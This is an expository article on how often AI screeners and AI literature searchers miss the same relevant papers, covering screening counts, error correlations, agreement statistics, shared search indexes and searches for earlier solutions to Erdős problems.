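The review covered research on how people interpret each other's gaze, for example when someone avoids eye contact. Screening for this topic is hard because many papers track eye movements without considering their social meaning, while others discuss the meaning in unexpected terms. The database searches returned 5,291 unique records. The lead reviewer removed 4,160 whose titles were clearly irrelevant, which left 1,131.

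The lead reviewer screened all of these alone. Four psychology students divided the same records, with one reader per record, and the study counts them as a single screener. The other seven screenings were runs of AI models through their ordinary web interfaces: four with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, two with Google's Gemini 3 and one with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In four of the runs, the model received the records in files of about 100, each in a new conversation. One of these runs repeated a GPT-5.4 run from the day before, with the same prompt and files. In two other runs, the model received all 1,131 records at once, and in the last it processed them ten at a time.

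All the screeners used the same criteria, and a record counted as kept if the screener marked it "include" or "unclear". The lead reviewer then applied the union rule to four of the nine screenings: the two human ones and the first runs of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 with files of 100. This left 922 records that at least one of the four had kept. The lead reviewer obtained the full text of 859 and judged 316 eligible.

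No screener kept all 316 eligible records. The lead reviewer kept 262, the students kept 260, and the two GPT-5.4 runs with files of 100 records kept 261 and 262. Gemini 3.1 did slightly better, with 265. Gemini 3 kept only 244 of them, although it kept 63% of all records, more than any other screener. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 did much worse when they received every record at once, keeping 211 and 209 eligible records respectively.

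### Counting the joint misses

The two GPT-5.4 runs with files of 100 kept almost the same number of eligible records. Both kept 247, the first run alone kept 14, the second alone kept 15, and both missed 40. The overlap formula, which assumes that the runs miss records independently, estimates the number missed by both as 14 × 15 / 247, or about 1, so someone who had only the two lists would have concluded that almost nothing was missing.

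Figalová and colleagues do not report error correlations, but these can be calculated from their counts by rearranging Gorbett and colleagues' formula for how often two models are both wrong. The two GPT-5.4 runs missed 17.4% and 17.1% of the eligible records. If their misses had been independent, both runs would have missed the same 3.0% of records, or about 9. They actually had 12.7% in common, which gives a correlation of 0.68.

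For some of the other pairs, the study gives only the number of eligible records that at least one of the two screeners kept, but the number that both kept can be found by subtraction. For example, GPT-5.4 kept 261 and Gemini 3 kept 244. Together they kept 295 different records, so 210 must have been kept by both. The table gives the results for six pairs. The formula's estimates and the correlations are calculated from the published counts. All the AI runs used files of about 100 records.

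| Pair | Eligible records kept by both | Kept by one only | Missed by both | Formula's estimate of joint misses | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, two runs | 247 | 14 and 15 | 40 | 0.9 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 | 210 | 51 and 34 | 21 | 8.3 | 0.17 |
| Students and GPT-5.4 | 225 | 35 and 36 | 20 | 5.6 | 0.22 |
| Lead reviewer and GPT-5.4 | 216 | 46 and 45 | 9 | 9.6 | −0.01 |
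| Lead reviewer and Gemini 3.1 | 217 | 45 and 48 | 6 | 10.0 | −0.06 |
| Lead reviewer and students | 212 | 50 and 48 | 6 | 11.3 | −0.08 |

The formula's estimate was far too low for the repeated GPT-5.4 run and too high for the two human screenings, which shared fewer misses than independent screeners would on average. With only 316 records, though, their correlation of −0.08 could easily be due to chance.

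In Chen's question-answering tests, the correlation was also much higher for repeated answers from one model (0.80) than for answers from different models (0.42), though both figures were higher than those here. More surprisingly, GPT-5.4 shared about as many misses with the students as with Gemini 3, so adding a person to an AI screener does not guarantee that the two will miss different things.

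The first GPT-5.4 run missed 55 eligible records. The second run missed 40 of those 55 (73%), Gemini 3 missed 21 (38%), the students missed 20 (36%) and the lead reviewer missed 9 (16%). Suppose there is a 50% chance that the 1,131 records include a certain paper, and that this paper is as hard to recognise as the average eligible one. If one GPT-5.4 run rejects every record that might be the paper, the chance that it is there falls to 15%. If a second GPT-5.4 run also rejects them, the chance falls only to 11%. If the second screener is Gemini 3 instead, it falls to 6%, and with the lead reviewer it falls to 3%.

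### The extra reading

Under the union rule, a second screener can only add to the pile of papers that someone must read in full. The first GPT-5.4 run kept 493 records. Each possible partner would have added a different number:

| Second screener added to GPT-5.4 | Extra records to read in full | Extra eligible records found | Total to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 again | 55 | 15 | 548 |
| Gemini 3 | 327 | 34 | 820 |
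| Students | 155 | 35 | 648 |
| Lead reviewer | 155 | 46 | 648 |

The second GPT-5.4 run added little reading but found few extra records. Gemini 3 found almost as many extra records as the students did, but it added more than twice as much reading. It kept 327 of the 638 records that GPT-5.4 had rejected, including 34 of the 55 missed records. Choosing 327 at random would have found about 28 on average.

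Its low error correlation with GPT-5.4 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because a screener who tossed a coin for each record would have a correlation of about zero with everyone and be of little use. The lead reviewer kept only 24% of the records that GPT-5.4 had rejected, but those included 84% of the eligible records that GPT-5.4 had wrongly rejected.

The two human screenings together kept 647 records and found 310 of the 316. The lead reviewer and Gemini 3.1 also found 310, but they kept 762 records, which would have meant reading 115 more papers. *SESR-Eval* (2025), which introduced a dataset for testing AI screeners, suggests that a useful screener should have recall above 95% and that about half of the records it keeps should be relevant. Together, the two human screenings came close to that standard, with 98% recall and 48% of the kept records verified as eligible. So did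 the lead reviewer with GPT-5.4 (97% and 47%). Neither of the AI-only pairs in the table reached 95% recall.

### Eligible records that nobody checked

All these figures depend on the 316 records being nearly all the eligible ones, and they may not be. The lead reviewer never read the full text of the 209 records that all four of the chosen screenings had rejected. Any eligible record among them would be a joint miss for every pair of those screenings, and the study would not have counted it. The later GPT-5.4 run that took ten records at a time kept 13 of the 209. A second look at their titles and abstracts found 11 clearly irrelevant, but the other two needed a full reading and did not get one. At least one of the four screenings kept a further 63 records whose full texts were unavailable.

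This gap biases the results most in favor of the human pair. A record that both human screeners missed could be counted only if GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 had kept it, whereas two humans also screened most of the records GPT-5.4 missed, and either could have kept them. If all the screeners had missed five more eligible records, the correlation between the human screeners would be about zero instead of negative. With 20 more, it would be 0.16, and the correlations for GPT-5.4 with Gemini 3 and for the repeated run would rise to 0.33 and 0.75. The order of the three would stay the same, but the figures for the human pair are a best case.

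The lead reviewer also had the advantage of later judging the full texts, so a personal reading of the criteria would have affected the screening and full-text decisions in the same way. Of the seven eligible records that only one of the nine screeners kept, the lead reviewer kept six. This may explain why GPT-5.4 and the lead reviewer had only 9 missed records in common, while GPT-5.4 and the students had 20, even though the lead reviewer and the students had almost the same recall.

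The study also covers only one review, on an unusually vague topic, and its models date from March 2026. ChatGPT helped write the prompt that all the models used, which could have given GPT-5.4 an advantage or led different models into the same mistakes. The large gap between repeating a model and using a different screener is probably the most reliable result, but the exact correlations could be very different in another review.

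### What agreement statistics measure

Most studies of AI screening report how often screeners made the same decision, usually corrected for chance, and do not count joint misses. Two common measures, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1, use the same formula as Goel and colleagues' similarity measure (CAPA) but define expected agreement differently. Both equal 1 when the screeners always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts.

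Kappa corrects for the agreement expected if two screeners decided at random but kept the same shares of records as the real screeners. If each keeps 3% of the records, this expected agreement is 94%, so even a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. For AC1, expected agreement is 2*q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the average share of records that the two screeners keep. When *q* is 3%, this is about 6%, so AC1 stays close to the raw agreement. Researchers often prefer AC1 when most records are irrelevant, because kappa can be very low even when the screeners rarely disagree.

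Neither kappa nor AC1 depends on which records are relevant. Suppose two screeners read 1,000 records. Both keep 10, each keeps another 20 that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 950. They agree on 960 records, which gives a kappa of 0.31 and an AC1 of 0.96. If the relevant records are the 50 that at least one screener kept, the pair has missed nothing. If they are instead the 10 that both kept and 40 of the 950 that both rejected, the pair has missed 80% of the relevant records, but kappa and AC1 are the same.

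In the gaze review, three pairs of screeners had similar AC1 values, between 0.44 and 0.49, but missed different numbers of eligible records together: 6 for the lead reviewer and the students, 9 for the lead reviewer and GPT-5.4, and 20 for the students and GPT-5.4. The two GPT-5.4 runs had the highest AC1 of any pair in the table, at 0.84, and the most joint misses. But a pair with low agreement can also miss many records together. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 both missed 21, although their AC1, calculated from their counts, was only about 0.24.

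*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (Yamoah, Schroeder and colleagues, 2026) compared a small model's decisions with a human screener's on 8,277 records, of which only 34 were relevant. At first the model kept nearly everything, so it missed none of the 34, and its agreement with the human, measured by AC1, was −0.86. After further training on a few hundred labelled abstracts, it rejected 86% of the irrelevant records and missed 3 relevant ones. AC1 rose to 0.84, while kappa was only 0.045. The trained model was much more useful because it saved so much reading, but AC1 had risen even though the model missed more relevant records.

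Yamoah and colleagues also ran the trained model three times with different settings for how much randomness to allow. All three runs produced identical decisions, so they missed the same records. The description of the method suggests that the model always gave its most probable answer, in which case the randomness setting would have had no effect. The second and third runs therefore provided no new evidence.

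### High agreement among models that miss half the papers

Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, measured agreement on a much larger scale. They compared nine models' decisions on 34,528 papers from 24 software engineering reviews; 12% of the papers were relevant. The AC1 between two models averaged 0.86 on the full set and 0.83 on a sample of 1,726 papers with a higher share of relevant ones. By the usual standards this is strong agreement, but individual models missed 34% to 58% of the relevant papers in the full set.

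Huotala and colleagues point out that high agreement could mean either that the models are reliable or that they make the same mistakes. They expect little benefit from combining these models because the models missed so much. The average AC1 does not establish that, as the invented example shows, but more can be said about the two models that agreed most, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Their AC1 was 0.94, and DeepSeek missed 53% of the relevant papers while Qwen missed 48%.

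The published figures imply that the two models disagreed on only about 5% of all papers. Even if as many of those disagreements as possible concerned relevant papers, at least 35% of the relevant papers must have been missed by both models. If their misses had been independent, that share would have been about 26%. The models clearly shared more misses than chance would predict, but even in this extreme case the error correlation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

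Some of the overlap must come from differences in difficulty between the reviews. On average the models missed 18% of the relevant papers in one review and 85% in another, and such differences produce shared misses, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Some of the apparent misses may also be errors by the original reviewers, whose decisions served as the answer key.

On the sample, eight newer models missed an average of 59% of the relevant papers, compared with 49% for seven older ones. Six of the newer models ran at a low reasoning setting, so they may do better at a higher one.

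### Why two models reject the same paper

Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening*, examined individual disagreements between people and models in six software engineering reviews to find out what goes wrong. All six used at least Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. In a review of time pressure at work, both models rejected a paper that the human screeners kept. Its abstract mentioned time pressure only in a vague sentence about the results. In a review of women's participation in open-source software, models rejected papers about related subjects, such as people leaving projects, because the abstracts did not use words like "participation".

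An abstract that leaves out the key information is a problem for any screener, as Affengruber and colleagues found with human screeners. Other errors are specific to one model, and a second model can correct them. Gemini often described a paper correctly but then made the wrong decision, apparently because an exclusion rule contained the word "not". GPT-4.1 mini did not have this problem.

Models can also catch studies that both human screeners miss. In the time pressure review, both people overlooked a study of time pressure and improvisation in a software team, and both models kept it. Mäntylä and colleagues recommend using several models, but warn that some misunderstandings may be common to all of them. Their example is the common belief that code review mainly finds functional faults, when research shows that most of the problems it finds concern how easy the code is to maintain. Models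 could all have learned the mistaken belief from public forums, which is a plausible explanation for shared errors, but the study did not test it.

### Combining models in practice

There are two opposite ways to use a second model. One is the union rule, which keeps a record if either model keeps it. Huotala and colleagues describe a two-model system that used this rule, tested by Thode and colleagues in 2025. It had an average recall of 99%, but only 27% of the records it kept were relevant. The best single model had an average recall of 98%, so a second model could not add much recall.

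*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) tested combinations of models and prompts on records from Cochrane reviews. According to the 2024 preprint, the best combinations found every relevant study. In Gartlehner and colleagues' crowd trial, single screeners and pairs both missed some.

Those results are much better than the gaze review's, for several possible reasons. Medical reviews often have more precise criteria, and a model that includes records more readily will miss fewer relevant ones. The perfect scores also came from the best of many combinations, and performance varied between reviews, according to the preprint. A team starting a new review would have to choose its combination before knowing which would do best. The answer key came from the published reviews, so a study the original reviewers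 also missed could not count against the models.

The other way to use a second model is to accept the decision when the models agree and have a person decide when they disagree. This saves a great deal of work, but nobody looks at the records that both models wrongly reject. In the gaze review, the two GPT-5.4 runs disagreed on 94 records. A person checking those could have recovered 29 eligible papers, but not the 40 that both runs missed. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, the person would have had 433 disagreements to check, and 21 eligible papers would still have been missed.

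Eicher and da Silva used a rule of this kind in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of software that analyses students' comments on teaching. Two models from different companies, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the full texts of papers without seeing each other's answers. One of the researchers judged a sample of 60 papers and reached a clear decision on 53. The models agreed with each other on 51 of those 53 (kappa = 0.92).

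The sample contained 38 eligible papers. Qwen missed 4, and DeepSeek missed the same 4 and one more. If their misses had been independent, both models would have missed about half a paper on average. The counts give an error correlation of 0.88, far higher than for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. The overlap formula estimates zero joint misses, because DeepSeek found no eligible paper that Qwen had missed. The correlation is very uncertain because the sample is small and the models were compared with only one person's judgement. Still, the results show that two models can share nearly all their misses even when they come from different companies and read the whole paper.

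Eicher and da Silva warn against treating two models as independent evidence. They restored the five papers from the sample that at least one model had wrongly excluded, which brought the number of included papers to 429 before they removed duplicates. But they did not extend this check to the rest of the 957 full texts. If the models wrongly excluded papers at the same rate there, the review lost roughly 60 more eligible papers. The sample was small and not random, so the true number could be much lower or higher.

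## AI searchers that use the same search index

The AI screeners in the gaze review all read records that a database search had already retrieved. Many AI systems now run the search as well. Systems from different companies may depend on the same search index, the stored collection of pages or records that a search engine can return. If they do, neither search can find anything missing from that index, so checking one system's claim of absence against the other won't reveal the gap.

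### Five steps from question to answer

An AI search usually involves five steps, and it can lose an item at any of them:

1. **Writing queries.** The model turns the question into search queries, or decides to answer without searching.
2. **Looking in an index.** The search tool can return only what its index holds.
3. **Ranking.** A component called the retriever ranks the contents of the index against each query and passes the top results to the model, sometimes just five or ten.
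4. **Reading.** The model reads the results, or only their titles, abstracts or opening paragraphs.
5. **Selecting.** The model decides which documents to use in its answer.

Chen and Koudas (2026) followed most of these steps in ChatGPT in *What Drives AI Citations?* They sent 651 questions about home internet service to a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, through an interface that shows the model's queries and the pages its searches return. For a typical question, the model wrote about four queries, received 26 pages and cited 3. Every page it cited came from its own searches. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of the ranking but only 3.5% of those ranked 11 to 20, so it was unlikely to cite a low-ranked page even after receiving it.

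An AI searcher sometimes doesn't search at all. In *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in a mode that let it decide whether to search, and it cited no web pages for most questions. When they asked about the cause of death of a boxer who had just died, it answered that he was alive.

A second model can repair some of these losses even if it uses the same index:

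| Where the search lost the item | Can a second model using the same index recover it? |
|---|---|
| Queries | Yes, if it writes different queries |
| Index | No |
| Ranking | Only if one of its queries moves the item up, or if it looks further down the list |
| Reading | Yes, if it reads more of the document |
| Selection | Yes, if it judges the document differently |

Each "yes" depends on the second model behaving differently from the first, and similar models may not. In Chen and Koudas's study, the model included a brand in its searches 67% of the time if it would have recommended that brand from memory, and 11% of the time if not. Two models that know the same brands will probably search for the same ones, and neither is likely to search by name for a company it has never heard of. The same is true of an obscure earlier study.

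### Papers that the retriever ranks too low

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured losses at several of these steps in *ScholarCatalyst*. For 207 recent computer science papers, they asked the lead authors which earlier papers had helped their project or could have. This produced 894 research questions with 4,845 target papers, counting a paper again for each question it belonged to. AI agents then received the questions and searched a collection of 190,896 papers, restricted to those available when each project began. Two of the agents used the same retriever, Google's Gemini Embedding 2, which compares texts by meaning and returned ten papers for each query.

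The collection contained every target, so no losses came from gaps in the index. But given the research question as its query, the retriever placed only 70% of the targets in its top 100. Of the other 30%, an agent running on GPT-4.1 put 4% in its own top 20, and one running on o3 put 6% there. Even if the two agents found no papers in common, both missed at least 90% of this group, or about 27% of all the targets.

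The agents also missed many papers that the retriever had ranked fairly well. Of the targets in the retriever's top 100, the GPT-4.1 agent left 43% out of its top 20 and the o3 agent left out 52%. The agents never saw some of these papers, because they saw only ten results per query, and they saw others but didn't select them. In one case, the o3 agent's first search returned two targets, in first and fifth place, and its final ranking included neither. Of all the targets, the GPT-4.1 agent saw 46% and put about 41% in its top 20, so it missed far more papers because it never saw them than because it didn't select them.

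A second agent might well keep a paper that the first one saw and dropped. It is much less likely to find papers the retriever ranks low, because rewording the question did little to raise their rank. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite 100 of the questions by adding detail, producing several versions of the same question, or inventing abstracts of imaginary papers to use as queries. None of these methods consistently improved recall, and the invented abstracts lowered it by about 20 percentage points. The targets were no closer to the questions, in wording or in meaning, than related papers that the authors had rejected, so a retriever that ranks by similarity had little basis for ranking them higher. Two searchers can evidently share a blind spot even when their index contains the missing item.

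Another agent searched the titles and abstracts for text patterns instead of using the retriever. With GPT-4.1, it did badly and recovered only 4% of the targets outside the retriever's top 100. With the much newer Claude Fable 5.1, searching for text patterns worked about as well as using the retriever. But the finished projects may have been in Fable 5.1's training data, so it is unclear how much of this success came from better searching.

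The task is harder than checking most absence claims, because whether a paper could have inspired a project is partly a matter of opinion. When three authors labelled the same project, the two coauthors picked only 43% to 60% of the papers that the first author had chosen. An absence claim usually concerns something more definite, such as a trial of a named drug. However, the test may understate how much retrievers miss. Kim and colleagues used two other retrievers to find possible targets that the finished papers had not cited, so an uncited paper that both ranked low had little chance of becoming a target.

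### Changing the retriever or the model

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) kept the collection fixed and varied the retriever and the model separately. It has 830 difficult questions and a collection of 100,195 documents. A question might ask for a person who matches five obscure characteristics. Each model answered the questions with two retrievers: BM25, an older method that matches words and gives more weight to rare ones, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which compares meanings. Recall here is the share of necessary evidence documents that the model's searches returned.

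| Model | Recall with BM25 | Recall with Qwen3 | Searches per question with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 62% | 79% | 22 |
| o3 | 57% | 73% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23% | 51% | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16% | 37% | 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23% | 35% | 6 |

Switching to the better retriever raised recall by 12 to 28 percentage points. Switching models made a larger difference, with recall ranging from 35% to 79% on the Qwen3 retriever. Much of that range probably reflects how many searches each model ran. GPT-5 ran more than three times as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Raising gpt-oss-20B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its searches from about 2 to 24 and its recall from 17% to 49%. These are 2025 models and newer ones are much stronger, so the comparisons are more useful than the absolute recall figures.

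Repeated searching also made up for poor ranking. When each whole question was used as a single query, BM25 placed 5% of the evidence documents in its top 100 and Qwen3 placed 48%. GPT-5 found 62% of them with BM25 and 79% with Qwen3, although it saw only about 110 results per question, five from each search. In ScholarCatalyst, by contrast, follow-up searches added few targets.

The kind of question probably explains the difference. In BrowseComp-Plus, a document that answers one clue often supplies a name or date for the next query. The ScholarCatalyst questions are open-ended, and a useful paper may share little vocabulary with them. Similarly, a claim that nobody has tested a certain drug for a certain disease is easier to check than a claim that nobody has had a certain idea. The drug and the disease give a second searcher definite terms to try, but an earlier author may have described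 the idea in different words.

Chen and colleagues report each model's average recall but not which documents it missed, so we can't tell how often two models missed the same ones. The test also leaves out material that is hard to find on the web. To build it, they took 1,266 existing questions and had o3 search the web for pages that supported the known answers. They dropped 124 questions because o3 produced no usable evidence, 137 because they could not download a page it had cited, and 175 after human checks. All the evidence for the remaining questions is in the collection, so the 21% of documents that GPT-5 missed were all in the index. A real search would also miss documents that the index lacks.

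### Research agents on the open web

*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial research agents on the open web. It gave each agent the topics of 72 published surveys of research on language models and counted how many of the 3,815 papers classified in those surveys the agent found. OpenAI's o3 found 21%, Gemini 15% and Grok 13%. The other four (Perplexity, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao) found between 3% and 7%. In a further test of three current agents, the best found 25%, mainly by listing more papers.

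The seven agents' recall figures add up to 68%, so together they would have missed 32% of the papers even if no two had found the same one. If their misses had been independent, they would have missed 48%.

Because these agents used their own search tools, the results don't show whether a given paper was missed because of the index, the retriever or the model. The 25% figure is also not a good estimate of an agent's chance of finding a particular paper on request. A survey includes only some of the relevant papers, so an agent that makes a different but reasonable selection gets a low score. The agents' lists were also short. The surveys had an average of 53 papers each, of which o3 found 11.

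### Which index a system uses

Google's products are the easiest to trace to a search index. Its AI model Gemini can base its answers on Google Search, and the AI Overviews that appear above ordinary results draw on pages available to the same search engine. For ChatGPT, the interface that Chen and Koudas used shows which pages the search returned, but a reader can't tell from those pages which index they came from.

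Comparing an AI searcher's pages with a public search engine's top results is not a reliable way to identify its index, because two systems can evidently rank the same index so differently that they share few top results. Chen and Koudas ran ChatGPT's own queries through Google and Bing, and 97% of the pages that ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from Google's top 50 and 99% from Bing's top 30. These figures don't rule out that ChatGPT uses one of those indexes, since 93% of the pages cited by Gemini, which does use Google Search, were also missing from Google's top 50.

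The interfaces also omit information a user would need to explain a miss. ChatGPT's interface shows a ranked list without the reasons for the ranking. Gemini's shows the queries and the pages it used, but not the pages it retrieved and rejected. If Gemini fails to mention a page, a user cannot tell whether the index lacked it, the retriever ranked it too low, or the model received it but did not use it.

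Academic search tools can be more open about their sources. *Idea2Prior* (Yang, Tao and Huang, 2026) describes a system that looks for papers matching a rough idea. The system combines web searches and the model's recall with Semantic Scholar, a free index of more than 225 million papers. It also uses Crossref, a registry of publication records, to check that a paper exists, and the preprint server arXiv to obtain texts. A second tool built on Semantic Scholar would share any gaps in that index, whichever model it ran on. Because the paper names these sources, a user can at least tell which ones a second search should avoid.

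### Material that AI searchers cannot reach

Website owners can restrict AI systems with a robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may access. They can use it to block Google-Extended, and Google says this keeps a site's content out of the training of future Gemini models and out of the sources Gemini uses for its answers. The site stays in ordinary Google results, and AI Overviews can still use it.

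For *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), Grossman, Smith and colleagues sent 11,500 queries to Google Search and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025, and recorded the AI Overviews that appeared. Google Search and AI Overviews each returned pages from 21 popular publishers for at least 20 queries per publisher. Gemini never cited any of the 21, all of which block Google-Extended. They include the BBC, Reuters, *The New York Times*, *Nature*, Wiley and ScienceDirect. The last three together publish or host a large share of the world's scientific papers.

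This is a serious gap for claims about scientific literature. Gemini may still find a blocked paper through a preprint, a PubMed abstract or a page that discusses it. If none of these exists, running Gemini again won't help, but an ordinary Google search might. Blocking may also have wider effects than Google describes. Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary Google results to cite sites that block the crawler, even though Google allows AI Overviews to use those sites. They call this surprising and could not explain it from their data.

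An index may hold only the title and abstract of a paper behind a paywall. If the paper reports a harmful side effect only in its results section, a search for that side effect may miss the paper. Yang and colleagues' system tried to download 150 papers and obtained 91. Paywalls probably caused some of the failures, though broken links and technical errors can also prevent a download.

Reading a paper's full text helps only after a search has found the paper. When Kim and colleagues let an agent read past the abstracts, its recall changed by at most 4 percentage points. The agent could read more of each paper it found, but its search tool still covered only titles and abstracts.

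Finally, some material exists only on paper. A library catalogue may list a thesis or conference volume that nobody has scanned, but no AI system can search its text. Systems share this blind spot even when they come from different companies and use different indexes. Only someone with access to the physical copy can check the text.

### How little their results overlap

The sources of two AI searches are likely to differ greatly. Researchers usually measure the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items the two lists share by the number of distinct items across both. Two lists of nine pages that share three contain 15 distinct pages, so their Jaccard index is 3/15, or 0.2.

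Even a single system can give different results when the same question is repeated. When Chen and Koudas sent ChatGPT the same question twice on the same day, the search queries it generated overlapped by an average of only 2.7%, and the pages it cited by 15%. Grossman and colleagues repeated 100 queries and found an average overlap of 0.46 for Gemini, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.78 for ordinary Google results. Results also drift over time. When Kirsten and colleagues ran the same queries two months apart, only 18% of pages appeared in both sets of AI Overviews, compared with 45% for ordinary Google results.

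Results from different systems overlap still less, even within one company. In Grossman and colleagues' main comparison, the average overlap was 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, 0.16 between Gemini and ordinary results, and 0.11 between Gemini and AI Overviews. Each product returned about nine sources per query, so any two typically shared only two or three.

*Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked four AI assistants 1,000 questions, such as which smartphones are the most reliable, and compared the websites they cited with those in Google's top ten results. It matched whole websites instead of single pages, which makes overlap more likely. The overlap still averaged only 4% for GPT-4o, 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15% for Perplexity.

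Systems built to find papers also return different results. Yang and colleagues gave 30 descriptions of research ideas to Idea2Prior and to the research modes of ChatGPT and Gemini. Each system could return up to five papers per idea. Papers that both systems in a pair listed filled 6% to 34% of the available places, depending on the pair and the difficulty of the descriptions.

### Different results with the same blind spot

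Two AI systems can find different things even when there is material that neither can reach. The lists contain only what the systems found, so these figures don't show that the systems search independently or that two together cover much more ground than one, though sometimes two do cover more.

Suppose 1,000 pages on a subject exist and an index holds 900 of them. If two assistants each choose ten pages at random from the 900, their lists will have no pages in common about nine times out of ten. But neither assistant can return any of the 100 pages the index lacks, and a user who compared the lists would see no sign of this shared gap.

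Two Gemini runs on the same query often returned different pages, with an average overlap of 0.46. But in the 11,500 queries of the main test, Gemini never cited any of the 21 publishers that block its crawler. More runs would have returned more new pages, but none from *Nature*, which is one of those publishers.

In *Grounded autonomous research* (Huang, 2026), three sessions of an AI agent searched the same fixed collection of 11,083 physics papers for promising research topics. Together, their reports cited 877 papers, and only 27 (3%) appeared in all three reports. The differences were useful, because two of the five research directions that followed came mainly from papers that only one session had picked out. But every paper outside the collection was a blind spot for all three sessions.

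Whether low overlap is a bad sign depends on what the searchers were trying to do. If both wanted a complete list of the same items, they cannot both have done well. Two searchers who each find 90% of the relevant papers must have at least 80% of the papers in common. More generally, if two lists contain only relevant items and have a Jaccard index of *J*, then:

average recall ≤ (1 + *J*) / 2

If two searches overlap by *J*, the fraction of all the different items found that both searches found, their average recall is at most (1 + *J*) / 2. This is because the lengths of the two lists add up to the number of different items found plus the number found twice. The number of different items cannot exceed the total number of relevant items, and the number found twice is *J* times the number of different items. With an overlap of 0.15, the average recall is therefore at most 57.5%. If the searches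 are also independent and equally thorough, each has a recall of 2*J* / (1 + *J*), or about 26%. High overlap, however, does not show that recall is high.

Most AI assistants look for a few good sources and then write an answer, rather than trying to list everything. If 200 web pages explain home internet prices well enough, two runs can each cite three pages, with none in common, without either run having failed. Kirsten and colleagues found that AI systems often covered much the same topics as ordinary Google results despite using very different sources, as one would expect if many sources were adequate. *Navigating the Shift* found that three of the four assistants overlapped more with Google on questions about lesser-known brands. Chen and colleagues suggest that fewer sites cover such brands, so the systems have fewer to choose from. The bound on recall still applies when many sources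 are adequate, but it shows only that each answer cited a small share of the usable pages.

An absence claim concerns one item or a small group of items, so how much two systems' ordinary answers overlap is a poor guide to how well they would check it. A test with known targets is more useful. Yang and colleagues' comparison included one, because each of their descriptions referred to a particular paper. With detailed descriptions, the systems found between 6 and 9 of the 10 targets, and the overlap between two systems' lists was 28% to 34%. With the vaguest descriptions, Idea2Prior found 2 targets, ChatGPT 3 and Gemini 1, and the overlap fell to between 6% and 16%. Although the three systems returned mostly different papers, they found at most 6 targets between them, so all three missed at least 4 of the same targets.

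The sample is small, and a vague description may fit several papers, so some of the other results may have been reasonable matches. Yang and colleagues warn that low agreement does not show that any system searches more broadly. The results also don't show why the systems missed those targets. A target might have been missing from every index, in which case a fourth AI system using the same indexes could not find it either. Or the retrievers might have ranked it too low for such a vague description, and a better query might be enough to find it.

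## A test case: looking for earlier solutions to Erdős problems

AI systems have also searched for earlier solutions to hundreds of mathematical problems, and some of the solutions they missed were found later. The problems come from Paul Erdős, who left over a thousand questions scattered across more than 1,500 papers. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), the mathematician Thomas Bloom found it hard to track which ones people had solved and which they had forgotten, so in early 2023 he began collecting them for a website. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 1,221 problems in the site's database on 17 October 2026, with 576 resolved and 645 open or unresolved.

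### "Open" as an absence claim

The label "open" describes the result of a search rather than a mathematical fact. According to a disclaimer on Bloom's site, Erdős Problems, the label reflects his current belief, and a solution he doesn't know of may exist. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025) write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* that, in practice, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

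Mistaken labels waste people's time. Mehtaab Sawhney, who wrote the paper's section on Erdős problems with Mark Sellke, spent some time on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students. He later found a paper, vaguely titled "On a problem of P. Erdős", that had already solved it.

### Ten solutions that people had missed

Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* traces the AI searches to an evening in October 2025, when Sawhney was browsing the site. He gave GPT-5 Pro, an OpenAI model, a screenshot of problem 339, and it found a published solution on the first try. Erdős and a coauthor had posed the problem in a 100-page paper that contains many other problems and has about 700 citations. Users of the site's forum had discussed the problem but hadn't found the solution.

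Sawhney and Sellke then asked GPT-5 about every problem labelled open. They gave it a link or a screenshot and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress, despite the label. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten others. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented solutions among its references, though it sometimes overstated partial progress.

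Other mathematicians, including Bloom and Terence Tao, soon began posting AI searches that had found nothing. Bubeck and colleagues call such a result a "soft certificate" that the published literature is unlikely to contain a solution.

### Proofs that several tools missed

Tao set up a public record of AI work on the problems. In January 2026 it listed literature searches tool by tool, and in three cases at least two tools had missed an existing proof.

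The first was problem 330, for which three AI tools missed a published proof. A set of whole numbers is an additive basis if every large enough whole number is a sum of at most some fixed number of its members. The basis is minimal if removing any member leaves a set that is no longer a basis. The problem, as stated in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 330*, is to find a minimal basis that contains a positive share of all whole numbers and in which each member is needed for a positive share of the sums.

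For problem 367, two tools missed a proof on the Erdős problems site itself. For problem 481, two tools reproduced a known proof without finding the original. A later ChatGPT search found the original, so those two failures did not come from a blind spot common to all AI searchers.

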